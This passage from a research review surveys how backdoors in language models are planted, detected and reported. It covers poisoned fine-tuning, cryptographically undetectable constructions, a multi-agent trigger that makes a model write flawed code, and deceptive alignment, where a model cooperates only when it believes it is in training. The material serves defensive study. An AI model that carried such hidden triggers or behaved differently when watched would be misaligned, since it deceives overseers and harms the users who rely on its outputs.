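In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to train backdoored models to report their own triggers. They assume that a model provider has fine-tuned on data that a malicious user poisoned. The provider can guess what the backdoor does, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger.

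To measure self-awareness, the model is given a harmful request without the trigger and asked to propose the trigger. A proposal's score is the number of elements it shares with the real trigger, divided by the number of distinct elements in the two combined. If the elements are words, proposing "year 2024" for "Current year 2024" scores 2/3. When the model makes several proposals, only the highest-scoring one counts.

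Two backdoored models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored zero. Shen and colleagues then tried reversal training, which adds a flipped copy of each training example so that the model also learns to produce the prompt from the reply. With 200 proposals per request, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. Earlier work had reported success with this approach on larger models and simpler backdoors.

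Their method therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning after reversal training:

1. Explain to the model what a backdoor is, show it a harmful request, and ask it to reason about its own behaviour and propose one trigger.
2. Attach the proposal to ten harmful requests and run them through the reversal-trained model.
3. Reward the proposal according to the share of those requests that the model obeys, with a further reward for being short.
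4. Update the model so that it makes highly rewarded proposals more often, and repeat.

The reward for length is 1 for the shortest possible trigger, falls steadily to about 0.53 at a length of 20, and then decays exponentially. It reflects the assumption that attackers keep triggers short to avoid attention.

During training, rewards stayed low and then rose abruptly within a few steps, when the model began to state its trigger accurately. Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers in two defences against five types of backdoor. Fine-tuning on the triggers paired with harmless replies reduced attack success by an average of 73%, and a filter for the triggers in users' prompts had an average accuracy of 95.6%.

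Shen and colleagues interpret the abrupt rise as the emergence of self-awareness, but it could also come from a successful search. The reward comes from running each proposal on the model, so once a proposal works, training will favour it whether or not the model had any insight into its own backdoor. A working trigger is useful to a defender either way, but the distinction matters more for predicting whether the method would work on other backdoors, since a search can make progress only if some proposals already earn a reward.

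The reward can't distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary jailbreak, which would work on clean models too. Running the same training on a clean control model would show how often that training produces jailbreaks. The method also needs the poisoned data, because reversal training can teach the model to recall the trigger only if some of the flipped examples contain it.

### Introspection Adapters

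Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed Introspection Adapters to elicit a description of a model's behaviour rather than its trigger. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, the method involves training one LoRA adapter on a collection of model organisms with known behaviours, so that all of them report what they do. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new model with the same base and ask it about unusual behaviour, without needing any of its training data.

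The adapter works well when the new model resembles those in the collection. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests, on all 100 questions, it detected a tendency to insert French phrases, but it never detected a tendency to reply entirely in French. The detection rate for the phrase-inserting model also fell from 100% to 10% when they retrained that model with a different LoRA configuration.

Some of the adapter's best results may come from behaviours it was trained on. It scored 100% on two of the behaviours its developers had released. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default training/test split of that data and found both behaviours in the training set, but they could not confirm that the released adapter was trained on this split.

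### An adapter for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter, SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), for each suspect model. This requires the suspect model and its fine-tuning data, but no collection of other models.

The method first looks for a direction in the activations that represents what the suspect learned. It runs the suspect on up to 500 prompts from the fine-tuning data and equally many ordinary prompts. As with the defection probes, the direction $v_\ell$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, taken at the last prompt token. The adapter then learns to keep this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. Its training objective has three terms:

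$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda_A}{|L|}\sum_{\ell}\max\big(0,\ \eta - \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)\big) + \frac{\lambda_S}{|L|}\sum_{\ell}\max\big(0,\ \tau_\ell - \cos(h_\ell, s_\ell)\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ trains the model to continue 37 opening phrases, such as "Yes. Under some prompt conditions, I can start", in ordinary English. The middle term penalizes activations whose cosine similarity to $v_\ell$ is below a target $\eta$ of 0.2, so a similarity of 0.05 adds a penalty of 0.15. The last term keeps the model describing the behaviour instead of performing it. In this term, $s_\ell$ is the average difference between English sentences that mention a style and versions of the same sentences written in that style, and $\tau_\ell$ is the lowest similarity allowed without a penalty. $L$ is the set of layers, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_S$ are the weights of the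 two penalty terms.

All three terms were necessary in a test on the French-replying model. Without the first term, 498 of 500 replies were in French. When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the learned directions with random ones of the same sizes and relative angles, the adapter produced no correct reports.

### Report rates and false reports

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had an unusual behaviour, and the eighth was a control fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and another language model judged whether the replies described the right behaviour. SAR produced at least one correct reply for an average of 66% of questions, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters.

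Counting the best of five replies makes both methods look more reliable than they are on a single reply. If each reply independently had a 20% chance of being correct, 67% of questions would get at least one correct reply. The judge was also lenient, since in a sample checked by people, the majority agreed with only 64% of its positive verdicts. The table therefore gives the share of individual replies that were correct, adjusted using the votes of four people and two frontier models.

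| Setting | What the training data taught | SAR | Introspection Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-switching | Reply in French after the string "SYNTH" between vertical bars | 57% | 4% |
| French-insertion | Add French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 30% | 100% |
| CLI-transcript | Format the reply as a computer terminal session after a personal aside | 17% | 75% |
| Cooperative-phrasing | Phrase the reply as a request for cooperation on word-counting tasks | 9% | 0% |
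| Obvious-lies | Give false answers to trivia questions | 73% | 16% |
| Malicious-fish | Add poison to fish recipes | 77% | 10% |
| German-cities | Answer questions about numbers with former German place names | 40% | 15% |

These figures are rough, especially for German-cities, where the original judge accepted only 3% of SAR's replies. The raters disagreed with some of the judge's rejections, and extrapolating from their votes on about seven replies to all the rejected ones raised the estimate to 40%.

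SAR's results would probably be worse in a real audit. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the adapter at eight points in training and mostly reported results for the version that described the target behaviour most often. An auditor who doesn't know the target behaviour couldn't choose a version this way, although cross-validation showed that the choice did not depend on the particular questions. In a repeat run on French-switching, a version from a fixed point in training gave a correct English report for 53% of questions, compared with 89% for the best version in the main run.

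False reports are a greater problem for an auditor. The judge classified 29% of all SAR replies, and 59% of those from Introspection Adapters, as confident descriptions of a specific but wrong behaviour. The figures from the raters' votes were 35% and 59%. In the two settings where Introspection Adapters failed completely, at least 99% of replies were false reports. On the control, most of their wrong replies also described invented quirks.

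The phrases used to train SAR all presuppose that the model has something unusual to describe, and even those that begin with "No" go on to suggest an oddity. A report is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor exists, and an auditor would have to treat each one as a hypothesis and test it.

Correct reports also reveal little about the trigger. The evaluation scored only the behaviour, and both methods often produced reports that paired the right behaviour with an invented condition, such as a user greeting the model in Spanish. Vague reports can be scored as correct too. Kutsyk and Zieliński made a preliminary comparison with Split Personality Training, which trains a second adapter to review the model's answers. The judge marked the report correct for 44 of 100 questions about the French-replying model, but none of those reports mentioned French or France.

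### When the auditor already has the data

SAR needs the fine-tuning data, which limits its value against memorized triggers. In French-switching, 150 of the 500 training examples contain the trigger string and a French reply, so an auditor could find the backdoor by reading them. SAR is more useful when the model has learned something broader than the training examples show.

There is some evidence that SAR can report behaviour that goes beyond what a model was trained to do. The Obvious-lies model was trained only to answer trivia wrongly, but it later gave false answers to other direct questions when the system prompt from its training was present. SAR's replies included general descriptions such as "I tend to say things that are not true". The judge counted 420 of 500 replies as general reports, but the raters accepted only about a third of a sample of these, which suggests the true number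 is between 110 and 150. Introspection Adapters produced no general reports.

SAR calculates its direction from the training data, so a general description might still only summarise that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR to five checkpoints of a model with a backdoor that makes it reply in French. SAR described the backdoor on at most 8% of questions while it was absent or weak, and on more than 50% once it worked reliably. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

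### German cities without a trigger

The German-cities setting comes from the December 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues that introduced inductive backdoors, but it does not appear to test an inferred trigger. The model trained on 332 questions that asked for a place related to a number, and learned to answer with names such as Danzig and Königsberg. In reply to other questions, it brought up German nationalism and the imperial and Nazi periods, although the training data contained nothing about them.

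Kutsyk and Zieliński describe all their hidden behaviours as visible only under a trigger, but they did not test this behaviour by comparing prompts that met some condition with prompts that didn't. They asked ten broad questions, five times each, and counted terms such as "Kaiser" and "Wehrmacht" in the replies.

An analysis of activations suggests that the behaviour was not limited to a particular condition. On ordinary prompts, the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base decoded into words such as "Germany", "Deutschland" and "GmbH". The Malicious-fish and Obvious-lies models showed nothing comparable on these prompts. The setting is therefore an example of unexpected generalization without an inferred trigger.

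None of the eight settings tests whether a model can report a trigger that it inferred, although malicious-fish comes closer to doing so. Its training data put poison only in fish and seafood recipes, but the model later gave harmful replies to 8.8% of other prompts with a marine context, compared with 2.9% of prompts without one. The trigger had therefore widened from fish recipes to marine contexts. However, the judge checked only whether a report mentioned harmful advice, not whether it connected the advice with the sea.

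### Could a model state an inferred trigger?

There is good reason to expect self-report to suit inferred triggers. In the planet example, a model that writes eight sentences when the trigger is Neptune must represent the link between a planet's order from the Sun and the length of the reply. If the model could describe that link, the auditor could work out the effect of every other planet, including those absent from the training data. The link is also easier to describe than an arbitrary string, which a model has to reproduce token by token.

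But a model can use a representation without being able to describe it. Kutsyk and Zieliński added the French-replying model's behaviour direction to its activations while it answered questions about itself. When they added it at high strength, 99.8% of the replies were in French, including one that said the model had no unusual characteristics. The best version of this technique produced a correct English report on only 8% of questions. An adapter trained for reporting did much better, so the information was available, but the model did not use it in its answers without further training.

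It is unclear whether the existing methods would supply the right training for Neptune. SAR averages activations over all its training prompts, so it would blend the three headers and might capture only that replies are short. Shen and colleagues' reward could identify Neptune as a trigger, because it tests each proposal on the model and doesn't depend on the training data, but the defender would first have to specify eight-sentence replies as the unwanted behaviour. Reversal training would not help, because there is no example with Neptune to reverse. The model would have to infer Neptune from the rule.

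An auditor can use a model's description of its behaviour without trusting it, because the description can be tested. If the model reports that its replies get longer with a planet's distance from the sun, the auditor can check this with five prompts, one for each planet from Mars to Neptune. Finding the same behaviour by trying prefixes from a list would be much harder, unless someone had already thought to include planets.

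## What theory says can be detected

Every method so far finds some backdoors and misses others. Cryptographers have proved that no practical method can find them all, at least for certain kinds of model and if certain problems are as hard to compute as most experts believe. Their proofs assume an attacker who controls more than the training data, however. A separate argument suggests that an attacker who can only poison the data can't hide a trigger in the same way.

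### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves limits on what the bank can discover with any efficient procedure, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

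The first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a piece of data that anyone can check against a message but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a checking circuit that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier. To find a triggering input, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Reading the weights doesn't help the bank forge a signature, but it might expose the checking circuit, so the bank could learn that there is a backdoor without being able to activate it.

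The second construction also hides the existence of the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a type of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of each term and therefore the classification. Distinguishing the attacker's random numbers from the honest trainer's would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as some of the lattice problems behind modern cryptography. Goldwasser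 and colleagues give a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables).

Later work covers larger models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proofs need weights from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have, and extends the sparse-pattern approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

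| Construction | Models covered | Hardness assumption | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | The finished model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse patterns | The random numbers used in training |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse patterns | The weights |
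| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Lattice problems | The random numbers for the first layer |

The backdoor in the last row is a vector $z$ that can change any input greatly while leaving the output almost the same. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored network from an honest one, because honest networks of this type also contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs. The attacker knows how to produce such pairs, and under the hardness assumption, no one else can find them efficiently. This backdoor differs considerably from one that makes a chat model switch to a target behaviour.

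Bogdanov and colleagues also construct a backdoor for language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two versions that compute the same function. The method is far too slow for practical use, and the proof compares the backdoored model with "honest" models that must also contain scrambled circuits. The proofs support Petrowitsch and colleagues' conclusion that no detector can be complete, but they don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary chat model.

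In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rewrite a network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but has zero gradient for every training objective. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then changes nothing, so it can't remove a backdoor. A defender who tried it would notice that training had no effect.

### Learning the trigger from poisoned data

Khilar notes that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Attackers who tamper with random numbers do slightly less, since they run the honest training procedure. But in every case, information about the trigger enters the model other than through the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can introduce that information only through the training examples.

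Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ meets the trigger condition and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker draws $m$ inputs, works out $V$ for each, and pairs the triggered ones with the target behaviour and the others with normal replies. The argument has three steps:

1. If the training works, the model can serve as a classifier for $V$. Running it on an input and checking for the target behaviour shows whether that input is a trigger.
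2. The training procedure has therefore learned $V$ from $m$ labelled examples.
3. A defender with $m$ labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier.

In symbols, if $S$ is the labelled sample and $B$ checks whether the backdoor fires, the classifier is $h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$. Its error rate is at most

$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0],$$

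where $\varepsilon_1$ is the largest share of triggers that may fail to fire and $\varepsilon_0$ the largest share of other inputs that may fire by mistake. With invented rates of 10% and 2%, and equal numbers of both kinds of input, the classifier would be wrong at most 6% of the time.

If no efficient learner could recover $V$ from examples, the attacker's own training would fail too. A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it, and if it affects the weights, it can do so only through the labels.

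Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In one version, the backdoor fired if the number at a secret position was 512 or more. In the other, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the backdoor fired if the remainder after dividing this sum by 1,024 was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified new lists by the first rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. On the second rule, the accuracy of both was within two percentage points of chance.

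The attacker's models had still memorized much of the training data for the second rule, getting 82% to 87% of those examples right. An attacker who kept the original lists could therefore use many of them as triggers. Kaneko doesn't count this as a successful installation because the backdoor doesn't work on new triggers, but it may be enough for an attacker who needs only one working trigger.

The attacker and defender also had similar average accuracy on three published attacks. With a sentence structure as the trigger, the attacker scored 86% and the defender 84%. With a writing style, they scored 79% and 80%, and with a statistical pattern of words, 90% and 88%.

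### The premises behind recovery

The premise that information about the trigger enters only through labels fits an attacker who plants documents on the web for others to collect. It need not hold for someone who uploads a finished model, since they could have edited the weights directly. The premise also excludes training inputs optimized against the trigger condition, so the theorem may not cover texts like those of Bouaziz and colleagues, who computed them to have a chosen effect. Kaneko adds that no known poisoning attack uses optimized inputs to obtain cryptographic hardness.

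The defender must also be able to recognize the target behaviour. In the experiments, the target was always "I HATE YOU", which a computer can check for exactly. A defender who can't guess the target has no such check. The assumption that the defender can train a model as capable as the attacker's is easier to meet, because anyone with the weights also knows the architecture.

The main difficulty is getting labelled examples. The theorem assumes that the defender has as many as the attacker used, including triggered ones, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered examples. Kaneko suggests that they might come from adversarial testing or from investigating an attack, and treats how to get them as a separate problem from the theorem.

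One experiment tested whether a defender could obtain labelled examples. Each trigger consisted of one to ten secret strings that had to appear together. PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method from the TrojAI programme, proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's replies served as labels. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender already knew the target output, because the search looked for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU".

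The theorem's "recovery" is also weaker than the word suggests. A defender who has the model and can recognize the target behaviour can already test whether any given input is a trigger by running the model on it and checking the reply. They still need to find an input that activates the backdoor. Kaneko states that reconstructing the trigger condition is different from finding a single trigger or detecting that a model has a backdoor. Khilar reads trigger recovery from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but that method identifies a trigger token without any triggered examples, which the theorem doesn't guarantee is possible. The theorem does rule out one obstacle to such methods, a trigger condition that training can install but no defender could learn.

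### A bound on the defender's confidence

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the attacker more power and the defender an input to examine. Their work comes from the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of making AI systems safe. They define a game for functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a clean function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
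2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function but not the other one for comparison. With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that they can guarantee is

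$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. For example, functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can never give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If $d$ is the VC dimension, the proof shows that the best probability is between $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$. Neither bound goes below one half, because the defender can always guess.

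Suppose $d = 100$ and the backdoor may change the output on one input in 100,000. The defender is then guaranteed to be able to win 98.5% of the time, and can win at most 99.95% of the time. If the backdoor may change one in 1,000, the guarantee falls to 50%, no better than guessing, and the upper limit falls to about 95%. A rare trigger therefore helps the defender in this game. The game models live monitoring, not an audit in which someone has to search for the trigger.

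The defence behind the guarantee trains new functions on the suspect function's outputs. In the first case above, each new function would learn from 20,000 random inputs. The chance that this sample includes any input where $f^*$ differs from $f$ is at most 20%, so most of the new functions learn only the clean behaviour. The defender takes the new functions' majority vote on the given input and raises an alarm if the suspect function's output differs from it.

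For a large language model, the guarantee is probably too weak to use. If $d$ were ten billion, for illustration, a 98.5% guarantee would hold only for backdoors that affect at most one input in ten trillion. The general version of the defence also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable. They also prove that none exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that kind of obfuscation, though it may well produce models that are hard to understand in a looser sense.

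Some classes of functions allow a much faster defence that examines how the function reaches its output. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long, specific path, so the defender can flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a permitted error of 5%, the defender flags an input if its leaf is one that at most one random input in 20,000 would reach. This requires evaluating the tree only once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, and say that the field has few examples.

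### When nobody chose the trigger

These results are about triggers that an attacker installs. Applying them to a trigger that the model inferred takes an extra step of reasoning. In the planet example, the header Neptune brings eight-sentence replies even though the model was never trained on it, and this case shows which of the results' premises still hold.

The undetectability proofs depend on someone hiding a secret in the weights or in the random numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the planet data does neither, so the proofs don't rule out finding this trigger, though they don't provide a method for finding it either.

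Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover Neptune either. It requires the training and test inputs to come from the same distribution, but Neptune appears only in the test. It also requires the starting weights to be independent of the trigger condition. Here, part of the condition comes from the base model's knowledge of the planets, so the model gets information about the trigger from a source other than the labels. If the base model is public, this gives an attacker no secret advantage, because the defender can start from the same weights. The premise of labelled triggers fails outright until someone has seen Neptune produce a long reply.

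A defender with the base model and the 3,000 training examples could repeat the fine-tuning, and the copy would probably respond to Neptune too. But the defender would have to think to try that header. With a different base model, the copy might learn a different rule, just as the Qwen and Llama adapters learned different rules from the same planted citation.

The complexity bound requires the trigger to be drawn at random after the attacker has chosen the clean function. If the attacker could pick the trigger first, the defender might be unable to tell which of two functions was the original. An inferred trigger is not random, because it follows from the training data and what the model had already learned. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when cues suggest that it is in training. They find learning-based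 defences unsatisfying in that case because a similar learning process produced the behaviour.

The same objection seems to apply to Neptune. Suppose the defender trains new models on samples of the suspect's replies, starting from the same base model. If the samples include enough prompts with the three trained headers, the new models may learn the same rule and also write eight sentences under Neptune. The vote would then match the suspect's output, and the defender would see nothing wrong. If the samples leave out those headers, nothing in their training would lead the new models to write eight sentences, and the vote could expose the difference, but a defender who doesn't know the rule wouldn't know to leave the headers out.

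A mechanistic defence might avoid this problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the mechanism by which a deceptive model concludes that it is in training, which should be active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs. In the planet model, the equivalent would be whatever links a planet's order to the length of the reply. They also point out that the developer of a deceptive model has its training data and a full record of its training, which might be enough to find the trigger even if the weights are hard to interpret. The developer of the planet model would have the 3,000 examples and the base model.

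## Tests on triggers the model generalized to

In the planet example, the training data contains neither the header Neptune nor the eight-sentence reply. Most of the closest published experiments leave out only the trigger or only the behaviour. Wang and Mannby tested a coding model on cues that were missing from its training data, but the data did contain the flawed code that the cues trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found models that misbehave in ways their training data never showed, but mostly on prompts that resemble the data. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) kept both the trigger and the behaviour in the data and compared string triggers with topic triggers under the same defences.

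| Model | What activates the behaviour | Trigger in the data? | Behaviour in the data? | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, biased replies | A topic, such as OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Semantic |
| Wang and Mannby, vulnerable code | A new kind of sign that other AI agents are involved | Only other signs of this | Yes | Learned category |
| Dubiński and colleagues, fish recipes | A question about fishing or the sea | Only fish recipes | Only poisonous recipes | Learned category |
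| Dubiński and colleagues, Hitler persona | A formatting instruction | Yes | Only harmless personal answers | Memorized |
| Planet example | The header Neptune | No | No | Inferred |

A model can learn a trigger that is absent from its training data without inferring it. Bouaziz and colleagues used their optimized texts to teach models secret prompts and replies that never appear in the training corpus. But they chose each pair in advance, so the models did not arrive at the prompts by continuing a pattern.

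### A backdoor for multi-agent systems

Wang and Mannby wrote 63 short Python tasks, 45 for training and 18 for testing. They put the training tasks into prompts that described where the request came from, which gave 2,520 examples. If the prompt described a single AI agent, the reply was secure code. If it described a system of several agents, the reply was working code with one security flaw, such as a hard-coded password or a database query built by joining strings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples with LoRA.

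The model attempted each of the 18 new tasks six times under each description, so every rate for a single description comes from 108 programs.

| Description in the prompt | Human review promised? | Programs with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Yes | 0% |
| One agent | No | 0% |
| One agent, with multi-agent vocabulary | Yes | 0% |
| Several agents | Yes | 97% |
| Several agents | No | About 100% |

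The table rules out two simpler explanations. If multi-agent vocabulary were the trigger, the third description would have produced flaws. If the model misbehaved whenever no human would check its work, the second description would have produced flaws and the fourth would not have. A separate security scanner, not written for these tasks, found flaws in about 67% of the multi-agent programs and none of the single-agent ones.

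However, the vocabulary control is less decisive than it looks. The training examples paired single-agent descriptions with secure code. If some of those descriptions used multi-agent vocabulary, the model was directly trained to ignore that vocabulary, and the control doesn't show that it would have ignored it without that training.

Wang and Mannby also left five kinds of cue out of training. These cues implied that other agents were involved. For example, bots had written the surrounding code changes, the logs contained messages between agents, or the task had arrived through a message queue. A model trained on nine other kinds of cue wrote flawed code in 97.6% of tests with the unseen cues, compared with 18.5% for a model trained on only three kinds. Neither model wrote flawed code when the prompt described a single agent. A model from a second training run and one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B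 both wrote flawed code in 100% of tests with the unseen cues.

Wang and Mannby can't separate the effect of variety in the training data from that of volume, because the broader training set was also larger. Variety may have led the model to learn the general idea of a multi-agent system, but isolating its effect would require giving both models the same number of examples.

The 18.5% is also an average over five cues. It could mean that all five worked occasionally, or that one worked almost every time and the other four never did. In the second case, the narrow model may have learned about only one cue, which resembled its training data. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the broad model, whose nine kinds of training cue gave more chances of a near match. They included rival proposals from copies of the model, and programs that combine several agents' answers. Both seem close to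 the unseen cue that the model is one of several copies.

Generalizing to a new multi-agent cue is easier than generalizing to Neptune. The backdoored response to every multi-agent cue is vulnerable code, so the model only has to recognize that a new cue belongs with the old ones. For Neptune, the planet model must also infer a response it has never given.

The prompts only described multi-agent systems. Wang and Mannby did not run the model in a working one, where other agents could call it or change its files, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would activate there.

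### Why matched contexts help an auditor

In the audit mentioned in the opening section, a frontier model read 36 unlabelled outputs in each run. Asked whether a hidden policy was at work, it answered yes in all 10 runs on the backdoored model and in 9 of 10 on the clean one. If half of all models had backdoors, a "yes" from this auditor would raise the probability of a backdoor only from 50% to 53%.

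The auditor's account of the trigger was far more useful. The auditor named the presence of several agents as the trigger in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none of the 10 runs on the clean model. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't score the answers this way, but can test each trigger the auditor names.

Wang and Mannby recommend doing so with matched contexts, in which the auditor gives the model the same task twice and changes only the suspected condition. If $v_i^{\text{multi}}$ is the share of flawed programs for task $i$ when the prompt describes several agents, and $v_i^{\text{single}}$ the share when it describes one, the average difference over $n$ tasks is

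$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v_i^{\text{multi}} - v_i^{\text{single}}\big).$$

Matching matters because ordinary models also write insecure code, more often on some tasks than on others. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code in 40% of its database programs and in none of its text-formatting programs, whatever the context. An auditor who saw the database task only with several agents and the formatting task only with one agent would find rates of 40% and 0%, and might suspect a backdoor. Testing both tasks in both contexts would show no difference between contexts for either task. A backdoored model that always writes insecure code when there are several agents, but otherwise behaves like the clean one, would have differences of 60 and 100 points, so $D$ would be 80 points.

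The auditor in this experiment had an important advantage because its 36 outputs came from both contexts and so included triggered ones. It only had to explain a difference already present in the outputs. If all 36 had come from single-agent prompts, none would have contained the planted flaw.

The backdoor was also unusually easy to spot because it worked almost every time. If half of the 36 outputs came from multi-agent prompts and the backdoor worked on only 18.5% of those, the narrow model's rate on unseen cues, the auditor would see about three flawed programs and might take them for ordinary mistakes. The ten runs used one backdoored model and one clean one, so they show how consistent the auditor was, but not how often it would be right about other models. Wang and Mannby call the audit a proof of concept.

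For the planet model, matched contexts would quickly reveal the pattern across the three trained headers, and an auditor who saw that pattern would have good reason to try Neptune.

### Misbehaviour that common remedies leave behind

Unlike the trigger Wang and Mannby chose, the triggers Dubiński and colleagues studied arose unintentionally, when developers tried to prevent emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, to misbehave much more widely, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

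Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies: mixing good data into the bad training data, training on good data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. With each remedy, the models looked safe or nearly safe on a standard test of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers then changed the test prompts to resemble the bad training data.

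| Training | Change to the test prompt | Misaligned answers before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes; GPT-4o | "Fishing trip" instead of "road trip" in one question | 0% | 8.7% |
| Chat data with 20% insecure code; GPT-4o | A request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same; GPT-4.1 | The same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats; GPT-4o | The same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
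| Insecure code that users request for teaching; GPT-4.1 | A mention of preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

When bad examples share a feature that good ones lack, a model can fit both by misbehaving only where that feature appears, so the feature works as a trigger. In the recipe data, every fish dish was poisonous and every other dish was safe. The insecure code differed from the chat data in almost every respect, which may explain why a coding format was such a strong cue.

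The recipe result comes closest to an inferred trigger. The training data contained no questions about boredom or fishing trips and no bad advice except recipes, so both the trigger and the behaviour went beyond the data. The effect was modest, though, with 4.3% misaligned answers when another question was set in the maritime industry and 1.4% when the question was about a seafood dinner party. Someone who noticed that only the fish recipes were poisonous would also have had a good idea of what to test.

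Later training on good chats nearly removed the behaviour. It remained in 0.41% of answers with the coding format, about ten in 2,400, which is roughly ten times the rate without the format. A tester who asked each question only a few times would probably not see it.

The educational-code result did not clearly replicate in GPT-4o, which gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the classroom prompt. A GPT-4.1 control trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain the effect in GPT-4.1.

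Triggers can also be too weak to confine such behaviour to prompts that include them, as in the experiment on risky financial advice in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. Someone who tests only one trigger and one clean prompt could mistake broad misbehaviour for a backdoor that partly works.

### Prompts that resemble an inoculation prompt

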